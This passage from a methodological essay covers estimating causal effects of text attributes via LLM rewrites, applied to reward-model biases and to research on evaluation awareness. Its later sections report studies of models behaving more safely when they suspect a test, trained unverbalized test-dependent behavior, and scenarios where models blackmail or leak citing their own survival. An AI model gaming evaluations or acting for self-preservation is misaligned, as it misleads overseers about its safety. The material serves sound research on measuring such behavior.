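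He and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that rewriting quality depends on whether the rewriter is adding or removing a behavior. They asked GPT-5 mini to rewrite responses to 50 prompts and had two language models rate the results from 1 to 10, with high scores for small edits that changed the intended behavior and nothing else. With a direct instruction, one judge gave an average of 9.4 for adding a behavior and 8.0 for removing it, and the other gave 9.4 and 8.4. He and colleagues then had a model find the passages where the behavior did or did not occur, and told the rewriter to edit there. This reduced the gap between adding and removing to about 0.3 points for both judges. The ratings combine failed removals with off-target changes, so they don't show how much of the original gap would bias a double rewrite. Editing specific passages still seems worth adopting.

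Even a local edit can change more than the intended behavior. In one example, the behavior was asking the user which type of wave they meant. The lower-scoring response ended with an irrelevant question about water on the moon, and the rewriter replaced it with the clarifying question. This raised the reward by 2.5 points, whereas removing a similar request from the higher-scoring response lowered it by only 0.3. Much of the 2.5-point increase may have come from deleting the irrelevant question.

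Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, make two parallel rewrites of the same response, one to ensure that the attribute is present and one to ensure that it is absent. Each text passes through the rewriter once, so changes cannot build up as they can in a double rewrite. The polish cancels if the rewriter polishes a text even when the attribute is already as requested. If it returns such a text unchanged, the comparison is the same as a single rewrite, and in the running example it would again give 1.4 for plain responses and 0.6 for flattering ones. Researchers can easily check how often the rewriter leaves the text unchanged.

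As further precautions, Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits that preserve length and content, steer their search away from attributes that need large edits, and use rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Of 17 candidate biases in a leading reward model, 10 passed their final test, which required that the reward model prefer the attribute and a language-model judge disprefer it. One was a preference for three spaces between words. Following up another bias, the researchers found that false but plausible details about invented events raised the reward by about 2.5 points. Agreement between rewriters makes it less likely that one model's habits explain a result, but it offers less protection against habits they share, such as correcting spelling or adding explanation when they lengthen a text.

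Researchers can also generate both texts from scratch instead of rewriting an original. To test for a preference for the word "AI," *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write two responses with similar content to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word and one without. The reward model under study gave the responses with "AI" an average reward of 5.84 and the others 5.23, and it preferred the response with the word in 76.9% of pairs. Because the same model wrote both texts, neither has had an extra round of polishing, but they may still differ in other ways. Scoring the same pairs with other reward models helps check for such differences. Four of them gave lower average rewards to the responses with "AI," so those responses were probably not better in some general way that reward models detect.

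Another option is to separate off-target changes inside the reward model. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) records how rewrites change the model's internal representation of a response. It reserves one dimension for changes common to many different rewrites and does not use it when editing the model to reduce its biases. For some attributes, it also subtracts the change caused by a matched control rewrite. This approach requires access to the model's internals, and an off-target change that occurs only when the rewriter adds a particular attribute could still end up in that attribute's dimension. For length, the paper checks for this kind of problem by testing whether lengthening and shortening have roughly equal and opposite effects.

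When rewrites serve as training data, the training can counteract unwanted changes. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a single rewrite to improve or degrade one quality of an answer, such as its factual accuracy. Because the rewrite may also change features such as length, they also pair the original and rewritten answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to score them equally. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the model learns not to reward their other differences.

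Some studies don't need to remove the polish that rewriting adds. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) compares originals with single rewrites to find which superficial changes sway a panel of language-model judges, then gives less weight to judgments that respond to those changes. Shin and Sala keep only rewrites that pass automated checks that the substance is intact. They deliberately leave in any average shift in the scores, because a consistent shift may itself be a bias they want to detect, such as judges rewarding a rewriter's polish when quality has not improved. The same shift would be an error in an estimate of the effect of flattery.

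## Rewrites that fail and originals that were mislabelled

The double rewrite cancels out polish, but it estimates the effect correctly only if the rewriter changes the attribute every time. Reber and colleagues' notation assumes this by defining a text rewritten to have an attribute as having it, and they check the assumption by reading outputs. Some of the rewrites they print look like failures. GPT-4o turned "You feel sick, and you're tired" into a milder version when told to make the response positive. When told to make the result negative again, it seems to have returned the text unchanged, since the printed excerpt and score are the same for both versions. It made a list of recommended musicians negative by changing the heading to "criticisms."

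Rewriters fail in several ways. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) uses a language-model judge to sort editing attempts into eight categories, including partial execution, purely cosmetic changes, unrelated output and unchanged text. The instruction can be treated as an assignment that the rewriter does not always follow, just as some patients never take a prescribed drug.

### What failure does to the estimate

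Suppose the rewriter succeeds 90% of the time when it adds flattery and 80% of the time when it removes it. If the original response is plain, the first rewrite flatters 90% of the time, and the second removes the flattery in 80% of those cases. So one text flatters and the other does not in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of pairs. In another 18% both texts flatter, and in 10% neither does. If the true effect is 1.0, the double-rewrite estimate is 0.72. Flattering originals give the same estimate, because they go through the same two steps in the opposite order.

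Reber and colleagues do not derive this result, and it needs assumptions beyond theirs. Flattery must have the same effect on every text, off-target changes must cancel, and the rewriter must not change a text that already complies. The chance of success at the second step must also not depend on what happened at the first. That last assumption is doubtful, because a rewriter can probably delete an opening compliment it has just added more easily than praise that runs through an original response.

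A single rewrite can fail only once, so with the same success rates the shrinkage factor is 0.9 for the 8,000 plain responses in the running example and 0.8 for the 2,000 flattering ones, or 0.88 overall. The second rewrite therefore protects against polish but shrinks the estimate more.

### When the original has the wrong label

If the rewriter never fails but the analyst uses the running example's classifier to choose each response's instruction, the rewriter is told to make 400 plain responses plain (the false positives) and 600 flattering responses flattering (the misses). A single rewrite leaves all 1,000 unchanged, so they contribute an effect of zero. The estimate is 0.90, which is the classifier's accuracy.

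The double rewrite largely avoids this problem. A plain text mislabelled as flattering stays plain after the first rewrite and becomes flattering after the second, while a flattering text mislabelled as plain stays flattering and then becomes plain. In both cases the two rewrites differ in flattery, because the instructions determine whether each one is flattering, whatever the original was like.

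| Rewriter | Method | Estimate with correct labels | Estimate with the classifier's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | Single rewrite | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Never fails | Double rewrite | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adds flattery 90% of the time, removes it 80% | Single rewrite | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Adds flattery 90% of the time, removes it 80% | Double rewrite | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The wrong labels raise the last estimate slightly because a mislabelled original needs only one successful rewrite instead of two. If the rewriter adds a second compliment to responses that already flatter, the double-rewrite estimate will be a little too high. If the second compliment is worth 0.5, the 600 misses would raise the estimate for the rewriter that never fails from 1.00 to 1.03.

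Wrong labels still cause trouble for an analyst who wants the ATT or the ATU. In the variant with two types of prompt, the true values are 1.8 and 0.8. A perfect double rewrite gives 1.58 for the flagged responses and 0.87 for the unflagged ones, because each group contains some responses that belong in the other. The two still average to the correct ATE of 1.0. An audit of the originals supplies the FDR and the FOR, and with those the analyst can solve for the ATT and the ATU:

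flagged estimate = (1 − FDR) × ATT + FDR × ATU

unflagged estimate = FOR × ATT + (1 − FOR) × ATU

This works if, among responses with the same true attribute, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the size of the effect.

### Keeping only the rewrites that pass

The obvious remedy for failed rewrites is to run a classifier on every rewrite and discard those that fail. Researchers commonly do something similar. *UNMASK* (2026), which tests whether text classifiers rely on spurious cues, regenerates each rewrite until one is accepted or the attempts run out, then calculates the effect from the accepted pairs alone.

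Filtering the rewrites with a classifier can make the estimate worse. Suppose the rewriter adds flattery to plain responses and succeeds 90% of the time. Without a filter, the estimate is 0.90. The classifier again passes 70% of the flattering texts and 5% of the plain ones. As in the earlier example of differential error, the flattery it passes is blatant and has an average reward of 1.85, while the tactful flattery it rejects averages 2.35. More than 99% of the rewrites that pass do flatter the user, but the estimate falls to 0.84 because the filter has discarded the most effective flattery along with the failures. Retrying until every response passes would still give 0.84, since the classifier would keep accepting the same kind of flattery.

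A filter can also make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a model is randomly instructed to write flattering or plain responses. Half of each kind answer feedback prompts, where the average reward is 1.5, and half answer factual questions, where it is 0.5. Flattery has no effect on reward. If 95% of the flattering responses to feedback prompts pass the filter but only 60% of those to factual questions do, 61% of the remaining flattering responses answer feedback prompts, and their overall average reward is 1.11. If all the plain responses pass, they average 1.0, so flattery appears to add 0.11.

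Dropping rewrites that fail a classifier's check can cause post-treatment bias, even if the classifier never errs. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) explains that this bias can arise whenever an analysis conditions on something the treatment affects. Here, the treatment is the rewriting instruction, which affects whether a rewrite passes. Excluding originals before assigning the instructions avoids this bias, but the estimate then applies only to the texts that remain.

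Language-model judges used to filter rewrites sometimes miss small changes in meaning, such as "often" becoming "always." In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), the best judge wrongly approved 18 of 78 rewrites and the worst approved 61 of 77. Judges were 23 to 60 percentage points more likely to approve the same change when it was part of a broader rewrite, so they may be least reliable with rewriters that make many off-target edits. Using a checklist reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points.

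Filtering can be reasonable for other purposes. Srivastava and colleagues kept the rewrites on which a baseline reward model was uncertain or wrong, because those were the most informative for training a better one. Applying the same rule when estimating what a reward model prefers would select texts by the outcome being measured.

### Dividing by what the instruction changed

A safer approach is to keep every rewrite and use the instruction as an instrument. The analyst randomly assigns each response an instruction to make it flattering or to make it plain, whatever it was like before. The procedure has three steps:

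1. Subtract the average reward under the "plain" instruction from the average under the "flattering" instruction. This is the effect of the instruction.
2. Find the share of texts that truly flatter under each instruction, and subtract one share from the other.
3. Divide the first difference by the second.

Suppose 90% of the texts written under the first instruction contain flattery, and 10% of those written under the second do. If texts without flattery have an average reward of 1.0 and flattery adds 1.0, the average rewards are 1.9 and 1.1, so the instruction effect is 0.8. Dividing this effect by the difference in flattery rates, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, gives the true effect of flattery, 1.0.

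The instruction effect is worth reporting first because it requires no labels for the originals or the rewrites. When the outcome is a reward model's score, the analyst can rewrite every response both ways and compare the two versions, which is more precise than randomly assigning one version to each response. Experiments on people usually have to randomize because someone who has read one version will react differently to the other. The same division also corrects the estimate from a double rewrite. In the earlier example, the two texts differ in flattery in 72% of pairs, and 0.72 / 0.72 is again 1.0.

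The ratio estimates the average effect for texts that flatter when told to and are plain when told to be, assuming no text does the opposite. If effects vary, this may differ from the average effect across all texts (the ATE). In the variant, if the instruction always works on feedback but changes only half of the factual answers, the ratio is 1.34 instead of 1.0 because it gives feedback too much weight. Calculating the ratio separately for each type of prompt and weighting each result by that type's share of the data gives 1.0 again, as long as the effect does not vary within a type.

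### Why label error now inflates the effect

Step 2 requires the true attribute. If an analyst uses the running example's classifier instead, it will flag 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 5% = 63.5% of the texts under the first instruction and 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 5% = 11.5% under the second. The difference is 52 points instead of 80, so the estimated effect is 0.8 / 0.52 = 1.54.

The same classifier shrank the difference in means from 1.0 to 0.705 because that method groups texts by their labels. The ratio groups texts by instruction, which the analyst knows for certain, and uses labels only in its denominator. Labelling errors make the instruction seem to change less than it did, so the denominator is too small and the estimated effect is too large.

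Yanagi (2017), in *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment*, gives the general result for error rates that are the same under both instructions:

ratio = true effect / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.65 here, so the correction factor is 1 / 0.65 = 1.54. Unlike the factor for a difference in means, this factor does not depend on how common the attribute is. The formula also holds when missed flattery earns higher rewards than caught flattery, because the labels never determine which rewards the analyst compares. A test of whether the effect is zero remains valid without correction, since the ratio is zero only when the instruction effect is zero.

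The classifier's error rates can easily differ between the two instructions. Suppose it misses only 10% of the flattery that the rewriter adds, which is blatant, but 60% of the flattery that survives an instruction to remove it. The flagged shares are then 81.5% and 8.5%, and the ratio is 1.10. Multiplying by the old J of 0.65 would lower the ratio to 0.71, which is further from the truth than 1.10.

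### Repairing the denominator

The most direct fix is to have people read a random sample of the rewritten texts from each instruction group, without knowing the instruction. They need to estimate only two shares, and with 200 texts from each group, the difference of 0.8 between them has a standard error of 0.03. That error alone would put the corrected effect between about 0.93 and 1.08. This takes much less work than auditing the originals, because nobody has to match errors to rewards.

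Yanagi's method, one of several that avoid hand-checking, uses an additional variable alongside the instrument. This variable must be related to the true treatment but must not change the error rates or the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated units. It can affect the outcome directly. The label errors must also be nondifferential, and the miss rate and false-positive rate must add up to less than one. The additional variable can be yes/no if the error rates are the same under both values of the instrument. Otherwise, it must take at least three values. In Yanagi's application, the treatment is a college degree, the instrument is living near a four-year college, and the additional variable is living near a two-year college. The uncorrected method overestimated the effect of a degree on wages.

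For rewritten texts, the most natural candidate, the type of prompt, fails in the variant because flattery has a larger effect on feedback. A second classifier could replace it if the two classifiers' errors were independent, but that seems unlikely when both are language models.

*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) uses three imperfect checks, which are survey questions that test whether participants paid attention or understood what they read. The analyst can estimate the true share who understood from the pattern of agreement among the checks, then divide the effect of assignment by that share. This requires that people who understood are more likely to pass each check, and that the checks' errors are independent both among people who understood and among those who didn't.

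Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which a news article framed a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as an issue of either public safety or free speech. The public-safety version lowered support for allowing the rally by 36 percentage points among all participants and by 40 points among those who passed all four attention checks. When they used three of the checks to estimate how many people were attentive, they put the effect on attentive participants at 48 points. The confidence intervals overlap, but keeping only those who pass can give a different answer from correcting for imperfect checks.

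An analyst could replace the survey questions with three readers or classifiers that judge whether a rewrite flatters, but would also have to change the divisor. Nakamura and Imai divide by the share who are engaged under treatment. In the flattery example, that share would be 0.9 and the resulting estimate 0.89. This is the average effect of the instruction on all texts that flatter when told to, including some that would have flattered anyway. To estimate the effect of flattery itself, the analyst has to recover the true share of texts that flatter under each instruction and divide by the difference.

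An analyst can still calculate bounds on the effect without error rates or extra measurements. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* (Ban, Kédagni and Acerenza, 2021) reviews earlier bounds by Takuya Ura and derives narrower ones. If rewards in the running example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, Ura's bounds on the effect are 0.80 and 1.47. The narrower bounds are 1.07 and 1.41, which exclude the true effect of 1.0.

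Their basic model assumes that whether a unit is misclassified is unrelated to the instrument. A classifier that misses 30% of flattering texts and wrongly flags 5% of plain ones violates this assumption, because it makes more mistakes in whichever group contains more flattery. The model's built-in test of its assumptions would not detect this violation. Ban and colleagues describe an extension that relaxes the assumption. For most language-model classifiers, whose two error rates differ, Ura's wider bounds are the safer choice.

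### The instruction must act only through the attribute

These repairs all fix the denominator, but the numerator is still wrong if the instruction affects the reward other than through flattery. Polish that is the same under both instructions cancels, as it does in the double rewrite. But suppose the rewriter adds extra polish when told to flatter, and this raises the average reward by 0.3. The instruction effect is then 1.1, and dividing by 0.8 gives 1.38, when the true effect is 1. The division increases the bias from 0.3 to 0.38, and the increase is larger when the rewriter fails more often. If 60% of texts flatter under one instruction and 40% under the other, the same polish gives an estimate of (0.2 + 0.3) / 0.2 = 2.5.

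A failed rewrite can violate this requirement too. If the rewriter adds a warm phrase that doesn't meet the written rule for flattery, the text still counts as plain, but its reward may rise. Nakamura and Imai describe the same problem in an experiment on spotting false news, where people who fail a comprehension question may still use some of the advice they read. In their simulations, an instrumental-variable estimate stayed badly biased even with nearly perfect checks, because treatment also affected the outcome directly.

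Better labels cannot solve this problem, so the analyst has to measure or control the other changes. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, alter a language model's internal activations to strengthen a chosen concept in what it writes. They then measure how strongly the concept appears, because the same adjustment works better in some contexts than in others. If a stronger adjustment does not produce proportionally more of the concept, they consider it more likely to be changing related concepts instead. Similarly, if a more forceful instruction raises the reward but not the share of texts that flatter, it is probably changing something else.

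Feldman and colleagues also adjust for the remaining differences using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. An embedding detailed enough to capture those differences also encodes whether the text has the concept, so texts with the concept have no comparable texts without it. They therefore remove information about the concept from the embeddings before adjusting.

Imai and Nakamura face the same problem when they use the attribute in a text as an instrument for what readers perceive. The prompt is random, but texts with the attribute may also differ in other attributes, so they adjust for those using the internal representation of the open model that wrote the text. They train a neural network to summarise that representation and to predict both the outcome and readers' perception with and without the attribute. From these predictions they estimate the attribute's effect on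 the outcome and divide it by its effect on perception.

This handles off-target changes that a raw comparison of instructions would count as part of the effect, but someone still has to code the attribute in each text unless the analyst assumes that the model always follows its prompt. The attribute must also be able to change while everything else stays the same. When Imai and Nakamura violated that condition in simulations of their main method, the 95% intervals never contained the true effect.

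## Comparing against control rewrites

Another way to correct for off-target changes is to have the rewriter reword a text without changing the attribute, measure the effect, and subtract it. In the earlier example, a rewriter that adds flattery to a plain response raises its reward from 1.0 to 2.4, and 0.4 of the increase comes from polish. A control rewrite of the same response changes the wording but adds no flattery, and its reward is 1.4. Subtracting 1.4 from 2.4 gives the true effect of flattery, 1.0.

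Like the double rewrite, this comparison is biased if polish has a larger effect in one text than in the other. But it does better than the double rewrite if polish builds up with every pass. Both texts have passed through the rewriter once, so the estimate is still 1.0, while the double rewrite gives 0.6 or 1.4.

### Three kinds of control

Yang and colleagues compare three controls for experiments that edit a prompt and record how a language model's answer changes.

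The first is a paraphrase that changes as much text as the edit under study. They calculate the share of tokens (words or word fragments) that the edit changes, then give GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to reword the original so that it changes the same share, to within half a percentage point, without changing the meaning. The size of the paraphrase affects the result. Llama-3.1-8B reversed its advice on whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in the medical question, and in 14% when they changed 60%.

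The second control adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the original, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." The third, plain resampling, runs the unchanged prompt several times.

| Control | What it holds constant | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Matched paraphrase | The amount of text changed | Length, and any meaning the paraphrase alters by accident |
| Irrelevant sentence | The presence of an added sentence | The amount of text changed, and the wording of the rest |
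| Resampling | The whole prompt | All effects of wording, since only the randomness of the output is left |

Resampling doesn't help with a reward model that always gives the same text the same score. For flattery, a good control might be to replace the compliment with a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Here is an overview" instead of "What a great question." A paraphrase may change the length.

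### How much outputs change, and in which direction

Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions whose answers should not depend on it. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the swap and 14.1% of the time after a matched paraphrase. The difference is well within chance, so the 14.9% figure is not good evidence of gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, with a p-value of 0.038, so the larger model may respond to gender itself, but only slightly.

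They also reanalysed an experiment that made four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colorful language. With three questions, two Llama models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests against the matched paraphrase. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colorful language and the smaller model. The five measures describe the same 24 comparisons, so a more informative count is that 2 of the 24 produced any significant result. With 100 descriptions, the tests could easily have missed small effects.

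The choice of control changed the conclusions. Of the 24 comparisons, 14 were significant against plain resampling, but only 2 of those 14 were also significant against the paraphrase. The two tests also use different statistics, which may explain part of the difference. Colorful language made the smaller model change its advice about managing at home 26 percentage points more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but only 17 points more often than the paraphrase. Even 17 may be slightly too high, because colorful edits typically changed about half of the tokens or more, and some of the paraphrases changed fewer.

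All five measures record the size of a change in the answers but not its direction, which an analyst needs to estimate the average effect of flattery on reward. Suppose flattery adds 0.2 to every reward, and any rewrite, including a paraphrase, also moves the reward up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average size of the change is then 0.43 for flattering rewrites and 0.40 for paraphrases, while the average signed change is 0.2 for flattering rewrites and zero for paraphrases. With 100 responses, the difference between flattering rewrites and paraphrases would typically be 2.8 standard errors from zero for signed changes, but only 0.7 for unsigned changes. Flattery can also change every reward and still have an average effect of zero, if it adds 1.0 to half the rewards and subtracts 1.0 from the rest.

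Yang and colleagues show that a signed estimate can detect an effect that barely shows in the model's answers. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. They coded swaps to female as +1 and swaps to male as −1, then regressed the change in the model's log-odds of "professor" relative to the paraphrase on this code. Because the sample contains equal numbers of swaps in each direction, any side effect that both directions share cancels. Making a person female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5. That would lower a 50% probability to 38%, but the model was usually so confident that its answer stayed the same.

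Their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios about decisions such as approving a loan, is harder to interpret. Changing the person from white to Black raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of answering "yes" by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 demographic changes differed significantly from a matched paraphrase. The 1.00 is a signed average, but the tests ignore the direction of each change. Paraphrases might move individual answers just as far but in no consistent direction, so the tests don't rule out a consistent preference. Testing for one would require comparing the signed average with the same average for the paraphrases.

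### Does voicing suspicion of a test change behavior?

Controls of this kind have become important in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, safety evaluations will make it look safer than it is. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Most experiments observe whether the model says so. Another language model reads its reasoning trace, the text it writes before it answers, and labels whether the trace mentions a possible test.

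Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) studied eight open-weight models on four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In one of their three designs, they varied where they inserted the sentence. The results below combine the eight models. Cohen's ω measures how much two distributions of answers differ, and by convention 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

| Design | Comparison | Result |
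|---|---|---|
| Labelled traces | Ten traces per prompt, split by whether they mention a test, with a majority vote on the answer in each group | At most 3.7 percentage points (ω up to 0.31), mainly on safety |
| Insertion a third of the way through | A sentence about being tested, against a sentence of unrelated self-reflection in the same place | Near zero on all four benchmarks (ω up to 0.06) |
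| Insertion at the start | The same two kinds of sentence | Larger effects; on politics, 11.3 points toward noncommittal answers (ω = 0.27) |
| Removal | Traces regenerated from before the first mention until none appears, against traces regenerated from just after it | Small (ω up to 0.12) |

The controls rule out some simple explanations. An alarming prompt may cause both suspicion and refusal, so the researchers compare traces from the same prompt. Inserting an unrelated sentence controls for the disruption of inserting any text. The removal control accounts only imperfectly for cutting a trace short and resampling, because the researchers keep resampling one arm until a judge approves the trace. Short traces have fewer opportunities to mention a test, so the approved traces may differ in other ways, such as length.

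Knecht and colleagues conclude that voicing awareness has very little effect on what these models do. Based on the insertion results, they think a model may settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. That would explain why inserting the sentence matters at the start but not later.

The combined figures hide larger effects in individual models. GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points toward left-leaning answers on the political benchmark, while other models moved toward noncommittal ones, so the shifts partly cancelled. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety. A signed average across models measures whether models in general shift one way, which is little help in evaluating a particular model.

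### Could labelling errors be hiding a larger effect?

In the first design, a judge's labels decide which traces count as treated, so nondifferential error shrinks the measured difference. Knecht and colleagues checked their judges by hand and report agreement between annotators above 0.7. Agreement alone doesn't determine the miss rate or the false-positive rate, but results for a similar judge suggest how large they might be. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with blind human labels for 40 traces. The labels matched on 90% of the traces, with a kappa of 0.80, which implies that about half of the traces mentioned a test. If the four disagreements were evenly split between misses and false positives, both rates were about 10%.

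If 20% of traces mention a test, those rates give an attenuation factor of 0.67, so an observed shift of 3.7 points would correspond to a true shift of 5.6 points. If only 5% of traces mention one, the factor is 0.32 and the true shift would be 11.7 points.

The second figure is probably too pessimistic. A judge with a 10% false-positive rate would flag about 10% of traces even if none mentioned a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate six models' outputs on an honesty benchmark, and it flagged at most 6.1% of any model's outputs, even counting weak signs of awareness. Most traces that don't mention a test are presumably easy to label. If the false-positive rate is 1%, the factor is 0.82 even when only 5% of traces mention a test, and the true shift would be 4.5 points.

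However, splitting traces within each prompt makes false positives more damaging, because one false flag among ten traces brings the whole prompt into the comparison. With a false-positive rate of 1%, this happens to about 10% of the prompts that never produce a real mention. If only a tenth of prompts ever produce one, nearly half of the prompts in the comparison would be included by mistake and contribute no effect. The true shift could then be about 7 points. These figures are rough, because the formula applies to averages but Knecht and colleagues took majority votes.

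The errors could also be differential, meaning that they depend on the outcome. For example, a judge might mislabel ordinary deliberation about whether to refuse as suspicion of a test. The false positives would then include many refusals, and awareness would seem to increase refusal more than it does.

Wrong labels cannot explain the near-zero effect of inserting a sentence partway through a trace. The researchers know which traces received which sentence, and they need the judge only to find traces that don't already mention a test. If the judge had error rates of 10% and 20% of all traces mentioned a test, fewer than 3% of the traces it selected would already mention one.

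Removal is more vulnerable to judge errors. Suppose two thirds of the regenerated traces still mention the test, and the judge again makes 10% errors of each kind. Then about 18% of the traces it approves will mention the test. If nine in ten regenerated traces still mention it, that share rises to half. Knecht and colleagues often reached their limit of 20 attempts, so this could be a real problem for some models.

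### A causal effect in Kimi K2.5

Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, reached a different conclusion about Kimi K2.5, one of the eight models. They used FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful requests styled as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They compared continuations sampled from just before a sentence that mentions a test with continuations sampled from just after it. Aranguri summarises the result in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* as showing that these sentences cause more refusals.

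Knecht and colleagues point out that this causal result comes from one model on one benchmark. But their benchmarks left less room for an effect. They used no jailbreaks, and unsafe or misaligned answers were rare, which they acknowledge limits how much safer awareness could make the models look. If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, suspicion of a test can lower that rate by at most 2 percentage points. Zhuang and Aranguri found that Qwen3-32B refused only 45% of the time on 55 FORTRESS prompts. Awareness may matter mainly when a model could easily either refuse or comply. That would reconcile the two studies, though nobody has shown it directly by running both sets of prompts through the same design.

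The before-and-after design also works better for some models than others. When Zhuang and Aranguri tried it on Qwen3-32B, 66% of the continuations from before the sentence produced the same kind of awareness again, often in the next sentence. If awareness raised refusal by 20 points, the two sets of continuations would differ by only about 7 points. Failed rewrites cause the same shrinkage, and dividing the measured difference by 0.34 would correct it if the effect were the same in every trace. Repeated resampling, as in the removal design, avoids the problem but introduces the selection described above.

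Combining different kinds of test awareness can also hide effects. Zhuang and Aranguri separated Qwen3-32B traces that mentioned a possible test of the model's abilities from those that mentioned a possible test of its safety. The model refused 35% of the time when the trace mentioned no test, 43% when it mentioned an ability test and 80% when it mentioned a safety test. Within the same prompts, the model complied 57% of the time when the trace mentioned an ability test and 25% when it mentioned a safety test.

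To check whether the wording caused the difference, they took one trace without awareness for each of 52 prompts and replaced a sentence with one of 11 short statements about being tested. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between the main pair of statements, one about following complex instructions and the other about the ability to refuse. According to the abstract and discussion, the statements about abilities led to more compliance, but the results section gives the individual shifts with the opposite sign, perhaps because it reports refusal as compliance. They compared these statements with each other and with "The user is testing me," but not with a sentence unrelated to testing. The experiment therefore shows that the kind of awareness matters, but it doesn't show how much either kind changes behavior compared with no awareness.

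### Recognising a test without saying so

A model may suspect a test even if it doesn't say so. Aranguri measured the probability that Kimi K2.5 would write "The user might be testing" at each point in a trace, and used the highest value as the trace's score. Whether a trace actually mentioned a test explained 0.4% of the variation in this score, while whether its prompt ever produced a trace that mentioned one explained 24.9%. Two traces from the same prompt may therefore differ in whether they mention a test even though the model was almost equally inclined to mention one in both.

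If recognition is mostly a property of the prompt, comparing traces from the same prompt that do and don't voice it holds recognition roughly constant and estimates only the effect of voicing it. A null result would therefore not rule out a large effect of recognition. Aranguri suggests that the effect on behavior could still come from the voiced sentence itself, which would be consistent with the experiment on Kimi K2.5.

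Two other studies support the distinction. Heidari and colleagues measured recognition from the models' internal activations and compared it with the judge's ratings of what the models wrote. The correlation stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, but nearly all the ratings were zero, so a high correlation was very unlikely. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints to Python code more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. The models still added type hints more often on test-like tasks than on ordinary ones, with a gap of 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. The experiment shows that behavior can change without any mention of a test, but not how often this happens in models that weren't trained to do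 it.

Knecht and colleagues accept that recognition a model doesn't put into words could have effects their designs miss. They also warn that newer models may be different because their training data now includes discussions of models gaming evaluations.

### The model's own words and foreign edits

The sentences that researchers insert may also be too unnatural to have much effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using scenarios where a model tends to blackmail someone or leak information as a whistleblower. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage these actions, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they resampled the model at the point of insertion and kept sentences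 it wrote there that expressed the same idea.

The foreign sentences had effects close to zero on the final decision. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The immediate effects on the reasoning differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 25 to 28% of the foreign ones. The share that changed the model's plan was similar, at 67% for its own sentences and 62 to 65% for the foreign ones.

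A language model responds in the same way to a sentence it wrote and to an identical sentence that someone pasted in, because it continues from the text in front of it. Any difference in effect between the model's own sentences and pasted ones must therefore come from the wording and how well it fits the context. The two kinds of sentence are effectively different versions of the treatment, and the model's own version is the one that occurs in ordinary use.

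Knecht and colleagues inserted a small number of sentences that were not tailored to the benchmark, so their insertion results may understate the effect of natural suspicion. This cannot fully explain their small effects, because the traces they labelled and the ones from which they removed awareness contained the models' own words. A better insertion experiment would sample many possible next sentences at the same point, then continue from some that mention a test and some that don't, so that both arms are in the model's own words. This takes many samples when suspicion is rare, about 100 per treated trace if 1% of the candidate sentences mention a test.

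Macar and colleagues also developed a removal method that resamples whenever the deleted idea returns and counts the attempts needed to remove it. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail or other responses. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. A dramatic sentence in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the sentence caused the decision.

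### Outcomes that should not move

A control rewrite changes the treatment and keeps the outcome. An analyst can also keep the treatment and measure an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, called a negative-control outcome. If this outcome differs between the two arms, something other than the treatment must differ too.

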